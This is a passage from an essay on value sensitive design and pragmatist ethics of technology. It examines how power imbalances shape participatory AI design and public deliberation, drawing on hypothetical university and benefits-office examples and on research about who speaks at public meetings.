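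In 2015 Nassim JafariNaimi, Lisa Nathan and Ian Hargraves applied this idea to design. They objected to identifying values first and then applying them, and argued that designers should use values as hypotheses for investigating a situation. Pozzi and Tacq (2024), in *From design intentions to critical practice*, describe VSD much as these critics do, as a process that specifies intended values as early as possible and works down from them to technical specifications. VSD's developers would reply that their investigations have no fixed order.

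Van de Poel and Kudina use Dewey's account to explain how technology changes values. A new device creates a situation in which people feel uneasy but can't yet say what the problem is. They try to make sense of it with their existing values, which sometimes don't help.

This happened with Google Glass, the camera-equipped glasses introduced in 2013. Google understood privacy as the wearer's control over their own data. But people nearby couldn't tell whether a wearer was filming them on a date or in a gym locker room, and some called the device "the end of privacy as we know it". Control over their own data didn't help people who didn't know a camera was on. People came up with other understandings of privacy that covered how people relate to each other, including the courtesy of not paying close attention to strangers.

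Van de Poel and Kudina call a reinterpretation for a single case "value dynamism", and "value adaptation" if it spreads to other cases. Their example is the right to be forgotten, which Europe recognised in 2014 after people had lost jobs over old photographs and found that past convictions dominated searches for their names. Occasionally existing values help so little that a new one develops, which they call "value emergence". Sustainability, for example, began as a local concern about forests and became a global value in the late twentieth century.

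They admit that the boundaries are debatable. A British law of 1974 already let people stop disclosing some past convictions, so the right to be forgotten may be less new than it looks. The categories are more useful for describing a change than for deciding whether it was an improvement.

### Privacy from both sides

At the university, a value sensitive designer could start from the definition of privacy as a right to determine what others learn about you. The designer would let students keep their card records out of the score, and the 200 who object would probably do so. To justify this, the designer could cite the survey, the list of values and, on Jacobs and Huldtgren's advice, the principle of respect for autonomy.

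A pragmatist might build the same opt-out but treat "privacy means control over your own records" as a hypothesis. After one term, advisers might see "no data" beside 200 names and start asking those students what they are hiding. The students would have controlled their records as the definition required, but advisers would be drawing conclusions from the choice to opt out. The pragmatist would conclude that privacy here also has to limit what advisers can infer. The university might hide the opt-outs from advisers, or stop using card records and rely on coursework for everyone, and check again the following term.

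A value sensitive designer could make the same correction, since both approaches let designers learn from use. While testing their work on browser cookies, Friedman and colleagues found that constant requests for consent might lead people to accept or refuse by rote, so they added "minimal distraction" to their criteria for informed consent.

The two approaches differ over what a failure is evidence against. A designer who treats privacy as a moral right would conclude from the advisers' questions that the design is bad or that the team defined the right too narrowly, but would still hold the university to that right. A pragmatist would also consider that privacy may be the wrong value for the situation. This makes it easier to notice when an old definition no longer protects anyone, but also easier for an institution to redefine an inconvenient value. The university might decide, for example,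 that privacy now only means keeping records safe from hackers.

### When the majority is content

If values can be redefined, pragmatists face a harder problem. Suppose the university goes back to using card records for everyone and adds a rule that students with high scores must attend a weekly daytime meeting or lose their grants. Dropouts fall from 100 a year to 70. But 60 students with night jobs rarely tap their cards during the day, so they get high scores even though their marks are good. They sleep through the meetings and lose their grants. They explain this to the other students, who listen and then vote 900 to 60 to keep the scheme. Nobody was afraid to speak, and the problem the university set out to solve has shrunk. If this result is unjust, a pragmatist needs to explain by what standard the inquiry has failed.

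Dewey's distinction between valuing and evaluating gives a first reply. The majority's contentment with the scheme is a form of valuing, which doesn't settle whether the scheme is good. The distinction rules out the view that whatever satisfies most people is right, but it doesn't identify what is wrong with this vote.

A better reply draws on Van de Poel and Kudina, who hold that whether a solution works depends largely on the external world, not on what people believe about it. The 60 students have lost their grants, even if everyone else is pleased. Dewey's standard was the consequences for everyone, so an inquiry that counted only dropouts stopped too early. Forester's critical pragmatists would make a similar point by asking whom the scheme works for.

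This reply would work if the majority had overlooked the lost grants, but they heard about the grants and decided that 30 fewer dropouts mattered more. The instruction to consider everyone doesn't determine how much weight each loss should get.

A Deweyan could also predict that injustice will keep causing trouble until people deal with it. Van de Poel and Kudina imagine a society with no concept of justice, where hungry people keep whatever food they have and those who go without get angry. Because people sometimes have food and sometimes don't, they may find that sharing suits them better, and justice develops as a value. But much of the pressure to share comes from people changing places. Most of the 900 students will never need a night job, and the 60 will eventually graduate or leave, so the university could go on treating such students this way for decades without much trouble.

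Thompson (2023), in *Ethics in the Innovation Process*, identifies a related weakness. In his account, inquiry starts from a disturbance, but institutions dominated by technical thinking can lose the ability to notice one. A university that watches only its dropout rate would see nothing to investigate. This helps explain how an inquiry can go wrong unintentionally. But an observer must already have some idea of what counts as harm to distinguish a university that has stopped noticing it from one that is rightly satisfied.

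The most promising reply relies on values that people bring from earlier inquiries. The 60 students can appeal to the principle that a few people shouldn't suffer serious losses so that others can gain, and point to many cases in which ignoring it went badly. On this view the principle is a well-tested hypothesis, and a single vote is weak evidence against it.

That gives the students a standard independent of the majority's present feelings, though not a completely secure one. Van de Poel and Kudina say that people judge a situation and the values at stake together, so the majority could conclude that the principle needs reinterpreting. In their own example, Jane and her brother Bob have four slices of bread, and Jane reinterprets justice to allow herself three because she is very hungry. They say it makes sense to involve Bob in the decision. Involving him would make it harder for Jane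 to exaggerate her hunger, but the 60 students were involved and still lost.

Appealing to past experience is also somewhat circular. To conclude that earlier societies did badly when they sacrificed a few people to benefit the rest, one has to count the losses of those few as important. Pragmatists therefore need a moral premise, just as VSD's designers do.

Designers who adopt an ethical theory can condemn the vote more directly, but only if they have the right theory. A utilitarian would add up the gains and losses and might side with the 900. Someone using principles like Jacobs and Huldtgren's could say that justice forbids the scheme, but would have to defend that ranking to students who put the dropouts first. This designer and a pragmatist who relied on well-tested principles would probably both restore the grants, but they would disagree about whether experience could ever give the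 university good reason to abandon the principle.

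## How power differences weaken value sensitive design

The 60 university students who lost their grants could at least explain their case before the others outvoted them, but many people who depend on an institution never get that chance. Value sensitive design's own developers admitted in *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) that the method's theory and projects had "not directly addressed the issue of power". Many projects had assumed that the researchers' practices, the organisation's policies or the law would lead everyone to do the right thing.

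Power here means the ability to get the design decision one wants even when others resist, which is roughly the definition that Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues (2021), in *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems*, use. In a project like the benefits office's fraud software, power can affect the result at six points:

1. Somebody commissions the project and decides what it is for.
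2. Somebody draws up the list of stakeholders.
3. Some of those stakeholders can afford to take part, and others can't.
4. The people who take part decide how much it is safe to say.
5. A researcher decides which of their words express a value.
6. Somebody can refuse the finished design, and everyone else has to live with it.

A group that controls one of these points may not need to control the others. If the office has already signed a contract for the software, it loses little by letting claimants attend every meeting and speak freely.

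### Setting the purpose and choosing the stakeholders

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 researchers and practitioners who had involved stakeholders in AI projects. One described targets that "come from the top of the organization, and then trickle down", and felt they needed to fight management harder on stakeholders' behalf. Another had to include the sponsors who had paid for the work among the stakeholders.

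Managers at the benefits office might adopt "reduce losses from fraud" as the project's only value. A claimant could then suggest using the same data to find people the office underpays. This might be the most valuable idea from the interviews, but the team would probably treat it as out of scope.

Value sensitive designers can reply that project values also help protect weaker groups. But Friedman and colleagues note in their 2017 survey that project values may be tied to funding. A sponsor who doesn't want to hear from claimants is unlikely to adopt a value that requires listening to them. The reply therefore works best where the law or a public process has already set the values.

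The list of stakeholders is easier to improve. One academic whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed, whose project ranked options in social welfare, had started "with the people we could easily contact" and regretted that the project left out the people it was supposed to benefit. The team meant well but had little time, and stakeholder tokens can help with this kind of oversight. When a team has to place a wooden doll on the table for each group, someone is more likely to notice that claimants have none, and adding one is easy.

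The choice of tokens depends on who is arranging them, though. Managers working alone might use one token for all "claimants" and miss the difference between a pensioner with a steady income and a cleaner whose hours change every week, and whom the software is more likely to flag. A welfare adviser taking part would probably spot this. Even after adding a token for the cleaner, the office still has to get an actual cleaner to attend.

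### Taking part and speaking freely

Participation takes time and money. Lisa Nathan, a value sensitive design researcher, studied an ecovillage whose members believed in equal access to information but used email, which put members with low incomes and limited internet access at a disadvantage. If the benefits office recruited claimants by email, it would lose some of the poorest. An interviewee in the study by Delgado and colleagues said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. A caseworker would be paid for those two hours, while a claimant might have to pay for two bus fares and a babysitter and miss a shift.

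The office could solve much of this by paying claimants for their time and expenses. Some people still couldn't take part, including young children and people too ill to sit through an interview. Friedman and colleagues recommend that members of the same group represent them or, if that isn't possible, that advocates do. An advocate is better than no representative, but may have competing interests. For example, a charity that depends on the office for funding may hesitate to call the software cruel.

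People who do attend may also hold back. Friedman and colleagues use the example of assembly-line workers, who have little control over the systems they work with, and advise designers to let such people contribute "in as risk-free a manner as possible". This advice is sound but hard to follow at a benefits office. Suppose a claimant wants to explain that the software misreads irregular earnings. Her best example might be the week a neighbour paid her £40 in cash for babysitting, which she forgot to declare. If she mentions it to an interviewer from the office, she gives the office evidence against herself.

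The office could hire an outside interviewer who promised never to pass on names. Claimants would then have less to fear from speaking, although a caseworker might still recognise a distinctive story in the final report. What people say can also depend on who else is in the room. Another project invited homeless young people, service providers and police officers to help design phone applications for safety. A young man who wanted a phone to record harassment by the police, as one did in an earlier study, might keep quiet about it with an officer present. Forester would treat this silence as predictable, because it follows from who has power over whom.

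Diverse Voices panels, which Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington developed for technology policy, deal with this better. Organisers convene a small panel from one group that policymakers seldom consult and ask it to criticise a draft policy before publication. Since panel members share an experience, such as living on a very low income, they don't have to defend it to anybody. They also need no technical training, because their expertise comes from their own lives. A panel of claimants could read the office's draft rules and point out, for example, that a seven-day deadline for answering a letter is too short if the letter arrives on the fifth day.

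These panels do a lot to get people to attend and speak candidly, but they meet too late. By the time there is a draft to criticise, somebody has usually decided that the office needs fraud software, and the people who wrote the draft can still ignore the panel's comments.

### Deciding which words express a value

After the interviews, researchers sort what people said into categories. For the study of cameras filming a public plaza, they wrote a 36-page coding manual with definitions and sample answers. They coded a remark about "your personal thoughts and feelings" as an appeal to privacy, but an objection that "my image" carried a different kind of property right as an appeal to property. Both remarks could come from people who simply didn't want to be filmed.

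A written manual has an advantage over a researcher's private impressions because other people can check it. But researchers write the manual, and Friedman and colleagues recognise that researchers also decide whom to hear, in what order, and what counts as "data", "findings" and "knowledge".

A claimant might tell the interviewer, "They treat us like criminals." The office may rewrite its letters if the researcher codes this as a lack of courtesy, or check whether the software wrongly flags some groups more than others if the researcher codes it as bias. The researcher could also decide that the remark is about the office in general and leave it out. The claimant probably wouldn't learn how the remark was handled. As a simple precaution, the team could show claimants the categories and let them object before the categories become requirements.

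Researchers can also treat participants' opinions as mistakes. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) cites AI projects in which researchers tried to "fix" those opinions instead of engaging with them. The participants knew what the projects were about and had agreed to take part, but they had no influence. A benefits office would do the same if it answered every objection with a longer explanation of the software's accuracy.

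### How a fair-looking survey can outvote claimants

The percentages in a survey can hide a power difference. In the benefits office's survey of 200 people, only 8 (4 per cent) strongly opposed option B, under which the software sends each flag, with reasons, to a caseworker. Value dams and flows would have removed the option if strong opposition had reached 8 per cent.

Now suppose that 190 of the 200 were staff, 10 were claimants, and all 8 objectors were claimants.

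| Group | People surveyed | Strongly opposed to option B | Share opposed | Result at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 190 | 0 | 0% | Passes |
| Claimants | 10 | 8 | 80% | Removed |
| Everyone | 200 | 8 | 4% | Passes |

The claimants might fear that a caseworker who keeps seeing flags beside a name will start to distrust that person, even if every flag turns out to be wrong. A value dam should catch this kind of serious harm to a few people.

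The result would have been the same if the other two claimants had also objected, because claimants make up only 5 per cent of the sample and thresholds usually range from 7 to 10 per cent. More generally, a group can block an option by itself only if *q* × *r* is at least *d*, where *q* is the group's share of the sample, *r* is the share of the group that strongly objects, and *d* is the threshold. With 80 per cent of claimants opposed and a threshold of 8 per cent, *q* must be at least 0.08 / 0.8, or 10 per cent, so the office would have needed 20 claimants among its 200 respondents.

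The obvious remedy is to apply the threshold to each group separately, which would remove option B. Ten people is a small sample, but their objections can't plausibly be dismissed as chance. If the office picked them at random, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all claimants who strongly object runs from about 44 to 97 per cent.

With separate thresholds, a single objector in a group of ten is 10 per cent and can block any option, so the office should survey more claimants, perhaps 100, of whom eight would have to object. Separate thresholds also help people who already have power. If the survey treats the office's 20 managers as a group, any two of them can remove an option, whereas in the combined count they would need 14 allies. Managers see each other every week and can agree on their answers beforehand, while most claimants have never met. If vetoes leave the existing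 checks in place, that probably suits the managers better than the claimants.

The combined count doesn't prevent this either, since all 20 managers could still block option B. Any low threshold protects a powerful minority as much as a vulnerable one.

Designers would do better to set a separate threshold only for groups that the system could seriously harm, and to ask objectors to name the harm. This would cover a claimant who might go a month without income, but not a manager who dislikes being second-guessed. Designers would then have to judge whose losses are serious before counting anything. They already make a similar judgement when they prioritise strongly affected stakeholders, so it makes little sense to abandon it when they analyse the survey.

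### Arnstein's ladder

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation, proposed a ladder of eight rungs for judging such exercises. On the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials try to educate or "cure" people instead of listening to them. Arnstein considered the next three, informing, consultation and placation, forms of tokenism. People gain real power only on the top three: partnership, delegated power and citizen control. According to *The urban right to AI* (2026), the ladder measures how power is distributed, not how many people attend. On this view, user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports count as tokenism if they give people no enforceable influence.

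The office's survey is consultation. It would move up the ladder, even with the same questions and arithmetic, if the office promised beforehand to drop any option that claimants blocked, because claimants would then have delegated power over that choice. Value sensitive design's methods therefore have no fixed place on the ladder, and a team that reports using dams and flows should also report whether the result was binding.

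Few AI projects get far up the ladder. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 papers on participatory work on AI systems. Their search terms included "value-sensitive", so their search was meant to include value sensitive design.

| What stakeholders could do | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Shape the user interface | 80 |
| Help decide the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Influence the model, such as its inputs, objective or decision thresholds | 8 |
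| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out AI as a solution | 0 |

Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. In 68 projects, researchers asked about preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and in 57 of these they asked only once. The typical participant could comment on how a system explained its results, but had no say in what it predicted.

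The zero in the last row partly results from how the researchers chose the papers. They looked for papers about designing AI systems, and a project whose participants rejected AI in the first month would rarely produce one. But the interviews support the same conclusion, because people often said they could discuss how to use AI but not whether to use it. The St Paul residents who stopped a plan to predict juvenile delinquency opposed it from outside.

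Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023), in *Power and Public Participation in AI*, applied Arnstein's ladder directly and similarly found that most of the work they reviewed informed or consulted people. They also found that papers often made it hard to tell how much power participants had. This is a serious fault because the field uses "participatory" as a term of praise.

A more recent collection, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), looks more encouraging. It maps 131 participatory AI projects, of which 39 were led by communities, 26 used co-design and only 6 were public consultations. People helped formulate the problem in 85 projects but helped develop the model in only 9. However, Mushkani accepted only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, which excluded much of the weaker practice that Delgado and colleagues had counted. Mushkani also warns that the collection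 is not a census, so while it shows that projects can give people more power, it does not show that most now do.

### Participation that mainly helps the organiser

An organisation whose project stays low on the ladder may waste people's time and also use their involvement to make a system look more legitimate than it is. Mona Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) gives examples of each, and all three could occur at the benefits office. If the office trains its software on old claims without asking or paying anyone, the claimants have contributed work. A single focus group would be consultation. Participation as justice would need a lasting relationship with claimants, who would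 help decide whether the office should build the software at all.

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, ask who should benefit most from participation. They worry that companies will use what they learn from a community to increase their profits and give little back. Managers in a public office face a similar temptation. If a journalist later asked about wrongly stopped payments, they could truthfully answer that they had consulted claimants.

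Consultation can still be worthwhile. Someone the office asks to spend 20 minutes checking the wording of a letter may be happy to do only that. Delgado and colleagues don't think every project should hand ownership to its stakeholders. The complaint is fair when an organisation consults people and then claims to have empowered them.

Sasha Costanza-Chock goes further in the 2020 book *Design Justice*, arguing that the communities a design affects should lead the work. Costanza-Chock, who is transgender, describes airport body scanners that require the operator to choose "male" or "female" and then flag bodies that don't match. Asking passengers about the scanner's screen would not have corrected the underlying assumption that every body fits one of those two categories. Mushkani describes design justice as a strategy for redistributing authority over design and matching a system's goals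 to a community's priorities.

Costanza-Chock also criticises value sensitive design for asking designers to be deliberate about values without committing them to particular values, and for leaving professional designers in charge. The first criticism is slightly unfair, because the method requires designers to consider indirect stakeholders, but the second is correct. At the benefits office, a value sensitive designer would ask claimants about the proposed fraud software, while a design justice project would start by asking claimants what they needed, and might never mention fraud.

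Design justice has its own difficulty with power, because someone must speak for the community. The best-organised claimants' group might consist mostly of pensioners, who have little to fear from a check on irregular earnings. A design justice project would also need money, and managers who want to reduce fraud are unlikely to fund one that may produce a tool for finding underpaid claimants.

In *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, Balch (2024) considers money the root of the problem. Large technology companies own the hardware and can hire the best people, so they largely decide which algorithms exist, and making one algorithm fairer doesn't change that. This describes the technology industry well, but it applies less well to a benefits office, where the government sets the purpose. Even in industry, a fairer algorithm can help the people it is used to judge without changing who has control.

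### When designers lack power too

Designers can understand stakeholders' values and still lack the power to act on them. Jacobs and colleagues studied teams whose products must work within a larger system that someone else controls. In 2017, Apple stopped iPhone apps from reading the hardware addresses of devices the phone was connected to. Some apps had been looking up these addresses in public databases to locate people without their permission. The change protected users' privacy, but it also broke apps that needed the addresses to provide network services. Even interviewing every stakeholder would not have let those developers offer both privacy and a working product.

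Jacobs and colleagues conclude that using value sensitive design meaningfully is "virtually non-viable" for outside developers on such a platform. This seems too strong, since they also point out that a developer can always choose to collect less data. Apple has also used the same control to give people more say. A later version of its software let users decide each time whether an app could have their location. This gave millions of people a choice that individual developers might never have offered, although Apple alone decided what kind of privacy they would get.

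Spreading power more widely doesn't remove the problem. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that no single company runs. After an attacker took cryptocurrency worth about $55 million, Ethereum's core developers wrote an update to reverse the theft, putting trust in the community ahead of the principle that nobody can alter past transactions. The update could take effect only if the people whose computers kept the record installed it. Most did, but a minority kept the old version, now known as Ethereum Classic.

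The people in that minority could reject a design and keep a working system of their own, a power that claimants lack. A claimant who rejects the fraud software can't go to another benefits office.

Jacobs and colleagues advise designers to check who holds power throughout a project, because it can affect the design at different stages. Apple's technical rules prevent some designs from being built, while its app store can reject a finished product. The benefits office might discover, after months of interviews, that its supplier's software produces a score but no reasons. Option B would then be impossible unless the supplier agreed to change its product. A large national agency might be able to insist on the change, but a small local office probably couldn't. Jacobs and colleagues think regulators must deal with problems of this size, including monopolies, because no design team can.

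### Domination by developers

Value sensitive design's replies help designers identify stakeholders, make it easier for them to attend and help them speak freely. They do much less to change who sets the purpose and who can refuse the result. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, explains why this matters even when designers behave well. Maas draws on republican political theory, in which domination means living under a power that one can't control. The subjects of a kind dictator are still dominated, because they could do nothing if the dictator stopped being kind.

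Maas argues that the people who develop and deploy AI systems dominate those the systems affect, for three reasons. Developers and deployers make the important decisions. The systems are often so opaque that it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a mistake. And wider social conditions make it difficult for those affected to fight back. A claimant whose payment stops may face all three problems at once, with no money for a lawyer.

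Maas becomes more critical of value sensitive design over the course of the book. In an early chapter, Maas recommends it, along with participatory design, because it gives people more opportunities to contest decisions while a system is being built. In a later chapter, Maas and Aarón Moreno Inglés object that designers still decide which stakeholders are relevant and what to do with their contributions. If designers can drop participants whenever they like, those participants have no control over them. Both assessments are reasonable, because a chance to object leaves claimants better off even though the office can withdraw it.

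The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has argued against wider participation in AI on the grounds that it is expensive and slow and can lead to worse decisions. In Himmelreich's view, AI also doesn't create new forms of coercion that would justify wider participation, because it is coercive only in places that already were, such as courts and public administration. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people can no longer opt out of AI in areas such as medicine and finance. Whichever side is right, claimants need some control over how the benefits office stops their income, because it could do so long before it had any software.

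Maas calls the alternative "design for non-domination". It requires participation with "teeth", meaning that developers can't choose to leave people out. The European Union's AI Act doesn't go this far, since its preamble only suggests that providers of risky systems involve outside stakeholders "when relevant". Maas and Moreno Inglés propose that the law place an independent person or body in the design process. This overseer would suggest whom to include and check that the developers had considered their views. Developers would have to publish what they heard and what they did about it, and participants could challenge that account.

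This would change the outcome of the benefits office's survey. An overseer would probably notice that only 10 of the 200 respondents were claimants, and the office would have to explain in public why it favoured an option that 8 of them strongly opposed. But the proposal gives claimants a right only to challenge how the office used their views, not to refuse the software. The overseer's independence would also depend on who appointed them. If the office's managers chose the overseer and could decline to renew the contract, claimants would again rely on the managers' goodwill.

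## Whether public deliberation corrects for power

Eight of the ten benefits claimants in the survey strongly opposed sending flags to caseworkers, but their answers counted for little in a total of 200. At a public meeting, one of them could ask the benefits office's managers why they still favoured that option, and the managers would have to reply in front of caseworkers, charities and perhaps a local reporter. Critical pragmatists rely on exchanges like this. Planning theorists have argued since the 1990s about whether these exchanges do much good when one side is far more powerful, and political scientists have more recently counted who speaks at public meetings.

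### Power outside the room

In 2000 the planning scholars Margo Huxley and Oren Yiftachel argued that theorists who studied communication had neglected the state and the economy. Their article began an exchange with Forester and others, which the International Journal of Urban and Regional Research lists under *The 'Communicative Turn' in Planning Theory*. On their view, a city could hold an excellent meeting about which flats to inspect first and leave tenants as weak as before, because the same companies would own the buildings and the tenants still couldn't afford to move.

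*The framing of power in communicative planning theory* (Westin, 2021) quotes a harsher claim that Mark Purcell made in 2009. Purcell argued that free-market governments need procedures that people accept as democratic but that can't fundamentally challenge existing power, and that communicative planning is one of them.

Forester replied to Huxley and Yiftachel in "Conservative Epistemology, Reductive Ethics, Far Too Narrow Politics". He wanted scholars to stop rediscovering power and look for where particular forms of it are vulnerable, since people can resist domination only there. In an account of his career written with colleagues, he says he has always assumed that power is unequal and then asked what planners can do about it. He also complains that critics overlooked his early chapters on political conflict.

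The charge of neglect is therefore unfair to Forester, whose scheme of distortions includes structural causes. But his reply doesn't help much where nobody can find a vulnerable point. A planner who learns that four companies own a third of the dangerous buildings can publicize it, and the city may then act. If the city also depends on those companies for most of its emergency housing, it may do nothing, however good the planner's questions are.

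### The planner as an interested party

Tewdwr-Jones and Allmendinger (1998), in *Deconstructing Communicative Rationality*, accept that communicative theory helps people analyse planning, but argue that it misses the political and professional realities of the job. Planners answer to an employer and have a career and reputation to protect, so critics accuse communicative theorists of assuming that whoever runs the meeting is neutral and well-meaning. That assumption would be a serious mistake in a data science team whose managers have promised a finished model by a set date.

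Forester never held that planners were neutral. In 1982 he rejected both the view that they can only do what powerful people want, which he called cynical, and the view that they always serve democracy, which he compared to the optimism of Voltaire's Dr Pangloss. He recognised that planners often feel less free to be frank than they would like, and that they may have to organise public participation for an agency that feels threatened by it.

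The criticism is stronger against the assumption that planners mean well. Westin examined 40 years of writing by Forester and two other communicative theorists, Patsy Healey and Judith Innes. In Westin's reading, Forester's planners want to make a difference and can. Forester's account is therefore less useful to residents whose planner is part of the problem.

Westin also thinks Forester treats power mostly as something bad that planners resist, although planners need to use it too. Suppose the landlords' lawyer speaks for 20 of the first 30 minutes of the housing meeting, and the planner cuts the lawyer off. The planner has made someone do something they didn't want to do, which Westin calls "power over", and most tenants would be grateful. Forester's stories contain many such acts, but Westin points out that Forester offers no general criteria for telling which are legitimate. The lawyer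 could reasonably complain of bias unless the planner had announced the same time limit for everyone at the start.

### Agreements between unequal sides

Agonists, who follow the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, object to consensus as an aim. *Habermas as an agonist?* summarises their argument that the ideal of consensus doesn't do justice to the deep differences within modern societies. If a meeting is held to agree on a housing score, for example, a tenant who wants no score at all can easily seem like the obstacle.

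Forester prefers working agreements to consensus. Such agreements often depend on the two sides having different priorities. He says people can disagree about what their gods require and still agree where to put the stop signs. In 2015, he and David Laws argued that a theory of conflict is incomplete if it ignores practical settlements.

He also doesn't think every agreement is a good one. Following Susskind, he asks whether an agreement is fair, captures the gains available to both sides, uses the best information and can be renegotiated later. These tests are sensible, but people could include everyone, find every available gain and still divide the gains very unequally.

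Suppose a settlement would be worth £90,000 to a landlord, who could start profitable building work, and £10,000 to the tenants, who would get repairs. Both sides would gain. The tenants may accept because they would otherwise spend another winter with damp walls, while the landlord can wait. To get a better share, the tenants would need an alternative to agreeing, such as a court that would order the repairs anyway. A mediator can't provide that alternative, though a city sometimes can.

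### Advice from somewhere else

Critics also object that communicative planning relies on Western theories and treats planning as much the same everywhere. Forester addressed part of this problem in a 2005 lecture in Johannesburg, which became *Exploring urban practice in a democratising society* (2007). At the time, his practice stories came from the United States, Europe and Australia, and he invited South African researchers to adapt his methods or discard them. His later books include cases about disputes over Native Hawaiian land rights and the work of planners in the Middle East.

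This is a good answer to the charge that he exports ready-made methods to other countries. But South Africa's planners had helped to lay out segregated townships under apartheid, and residents who had lived through that could reasonably distrust an official's invitation to talk. Migrants without legal papers might also distrust an invitation to a meeting at city hall. A researcher who adapts the interview questions still has to persuade them that it is safe to come.

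### What counted as rational in Aalborg

The Danish scholar Bent Flyvbjerg studied how power affected one plan over many years. Planners in Aalborg wanted to limit car use in the city centre. Local business leaders believed that shops depended on customers who drove, and they had good access to politicians and officials. Under their influence, the city weakened or dropped measures that restricted cars but went ahead with others, and traffic in the centre grew.

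In his 1998 book *Rationality and Power*, Flyvbjerg concludes that powerful people largely decide what counts as rational. They don't need to refute a study if they can get officials to ignore it. A planner who expects the better argument to win will therefore misunderstand how decisions are made. In 2002 Flyvbjerg and Tim Richardson urged planning theorists to accept that power is unavoidable and that it can be productive as well as destructive.

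Forester praised Flyvbjerg's work, and his general answer to studies of power is the one he gave Huxley and Yiftachel. But Aalborg raises a specific problem for his advice that planners talk to opposing sides separately, because private contacts helped business leaders there get what they wanted. Separate conversations can protect a frightened tenant, but they can also let a landlord block a proposal out of public view. A city could reduce this risk by publishing which organisations its staff met and what changed afterwards, without naming individual tenants.

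### Who speaks at public meetings

Aalborg is a single case, and researchers need to study many meetings to see who usually dominates. For *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), Einstein, Palmer and Glick coded more than 3,000 comments from the minutes of planning and zoning board meetings about new housing in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns, then matched the speakers to a voter file. Older people, men, long-standing residents, homeowners and people who voted in local elections were all more likely to speak.

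About 73 per cent of the speakers owned their homes, compared with about 46 per cent of registered voters. Homeowners were therefore about 3.2 times as likely to speak as other voters ((73/46) ÷ (27/54)). About 63 per cent of the comments opposed the proposed housing and 15 per cent supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, more than half the voters in these places had supported the state's affordable housing law.

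The referendum is an imperfect comparison, because people can support affordable housing in general and still object to a tall building next door. Comparing speakers with voters probably understates the imbalance, since the voter file omits residents who can't vote or haven't registered. The pattern also appears outside Massachusetts. Yoder (2020), in *Does Property Ownership Lead to Participation in Local Politics?*, used property records from California and Texas and also found large inequalities in who speaks at city council meetings.

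Inconvenience doesn't seem to fully explain who takes part in public meetings. Einstein and colleagues returned to the same Massachusetts places after meetings moved online during the pandemic, which let people comment from home. Participants were still older, whiter and more likely to own their homes than other voters. In *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, Martin and Venugopal (2026) found that fewer people spoke after local governments ended remote access, but the mix of speakers didn't clearly change.

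So people's reasons for attending probably matter more than the journey. A homeowner who expects a new building to block the light knows what is at stake. The people who would live there usually don't know it yet. Benefit claimants know what they could lose, which gives them a stronger reason to attend, but they also have more to fear from speaking.

These findings are stronger evidence against ordinary public hearings than against the discussions Forester recommends. At a typical zoning hearing, residents speak to a board for a few minutes about an existing proposal, and they don't have to answer one another. Forester wants planners to invite people earlier and help them negotiate. But a data science team that follows the recommendation to hold public meetings will probably start by booking a hall and announcing a date. If it does nothing more, it can expect a crowd like the ones in Massachusetts.

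### Who speaks inside a group

Some members can dominate even a well-chosen group. For *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker put 470 people into 94 groups of five, with between zero and five women in each. The researchers told each group to agree on a rule for redistributing income, some by majority and others unanimously.

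Under majority rule, women who were outnumbered spoke much less than men and had less influence in the group. The gap disappeared in groups with many women under majority rule and in groups with few women under a unanimous rule. The unanimous rule probably helped because the men couldn't reach a decision without the women, so they had to take an interest in what the women thought.

Here, a requirement to agree helped people who were outnumbered. This complicates the case against consensus, since agonists worry that pressure to agree will silence people. If the result extends beyond gender, the benefits office should require unanimity in a group of four caseworkers and one claimant, but use a majority vote in a group of four claimants and one caseworker. A veto for the lone caseworker would protect someone who already has the office's support.

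The experiment can't show how a claimant would behave in front of an official who could stop their income, because its members were mostly strangers who had no such power over one another. A claimant might be too afraid to use a veto, in which case it would be of little use to them.

### Choosing people by lot

Organisers can avoid relying on whoever turns up by choosing participants at random. The organisers of Climate Assembly UK, a 2020 assembly on how the country should reduce its emissions, posted 30,000 invitations, and about 1,700 people (roughly 6 per cent) volunteered. The organisers then drew 110 members by lot so that the group resembled the population in age, sex, education, ethnicity and other respects, and paid them for attending.

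This removes the advantage that homeowners have at an open meeting, but organisers can only balance characteristics they have measured. People who agree to several weekends of discussion may still be unusually confident or interested in politics.

A simple lottery also does little for small groups. If claimants made up 5 per cent of adults, an assembly of 100 would have about five of them, and a randomly chosen table of ten would have none about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). The benefits office would do better to draw half the members by lot from its claimants and the rest from everyone else. It would then have to say openly that the assembly gave claimants extra weight.

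There is some evidence that such invitations would appeal to people who avoid ordinary politics. *Who Wants to Deliberate—And Why?* (Michael Neblo and colleagues, 2010) found that younger people, racial minorities and people on low incomes were especially willing to deliberate. This supports Forester's view that organisers shouldn't assume people who are absent are indifferent.

Facilitation seems to help too. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood and colleagues examined 21 Deliberative Polls, events at which random samples of people read balanced briefings and talk in small groups with trained moderators. Across 2,601 group-issue pairs, opinions didn't routinely move towards those of men or of richer or better-educated people. One of the researchers, James Fishkin, invented the format. Because the polls combine random selection, briefings and moderation, the results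 can't show which of these has the most effect.

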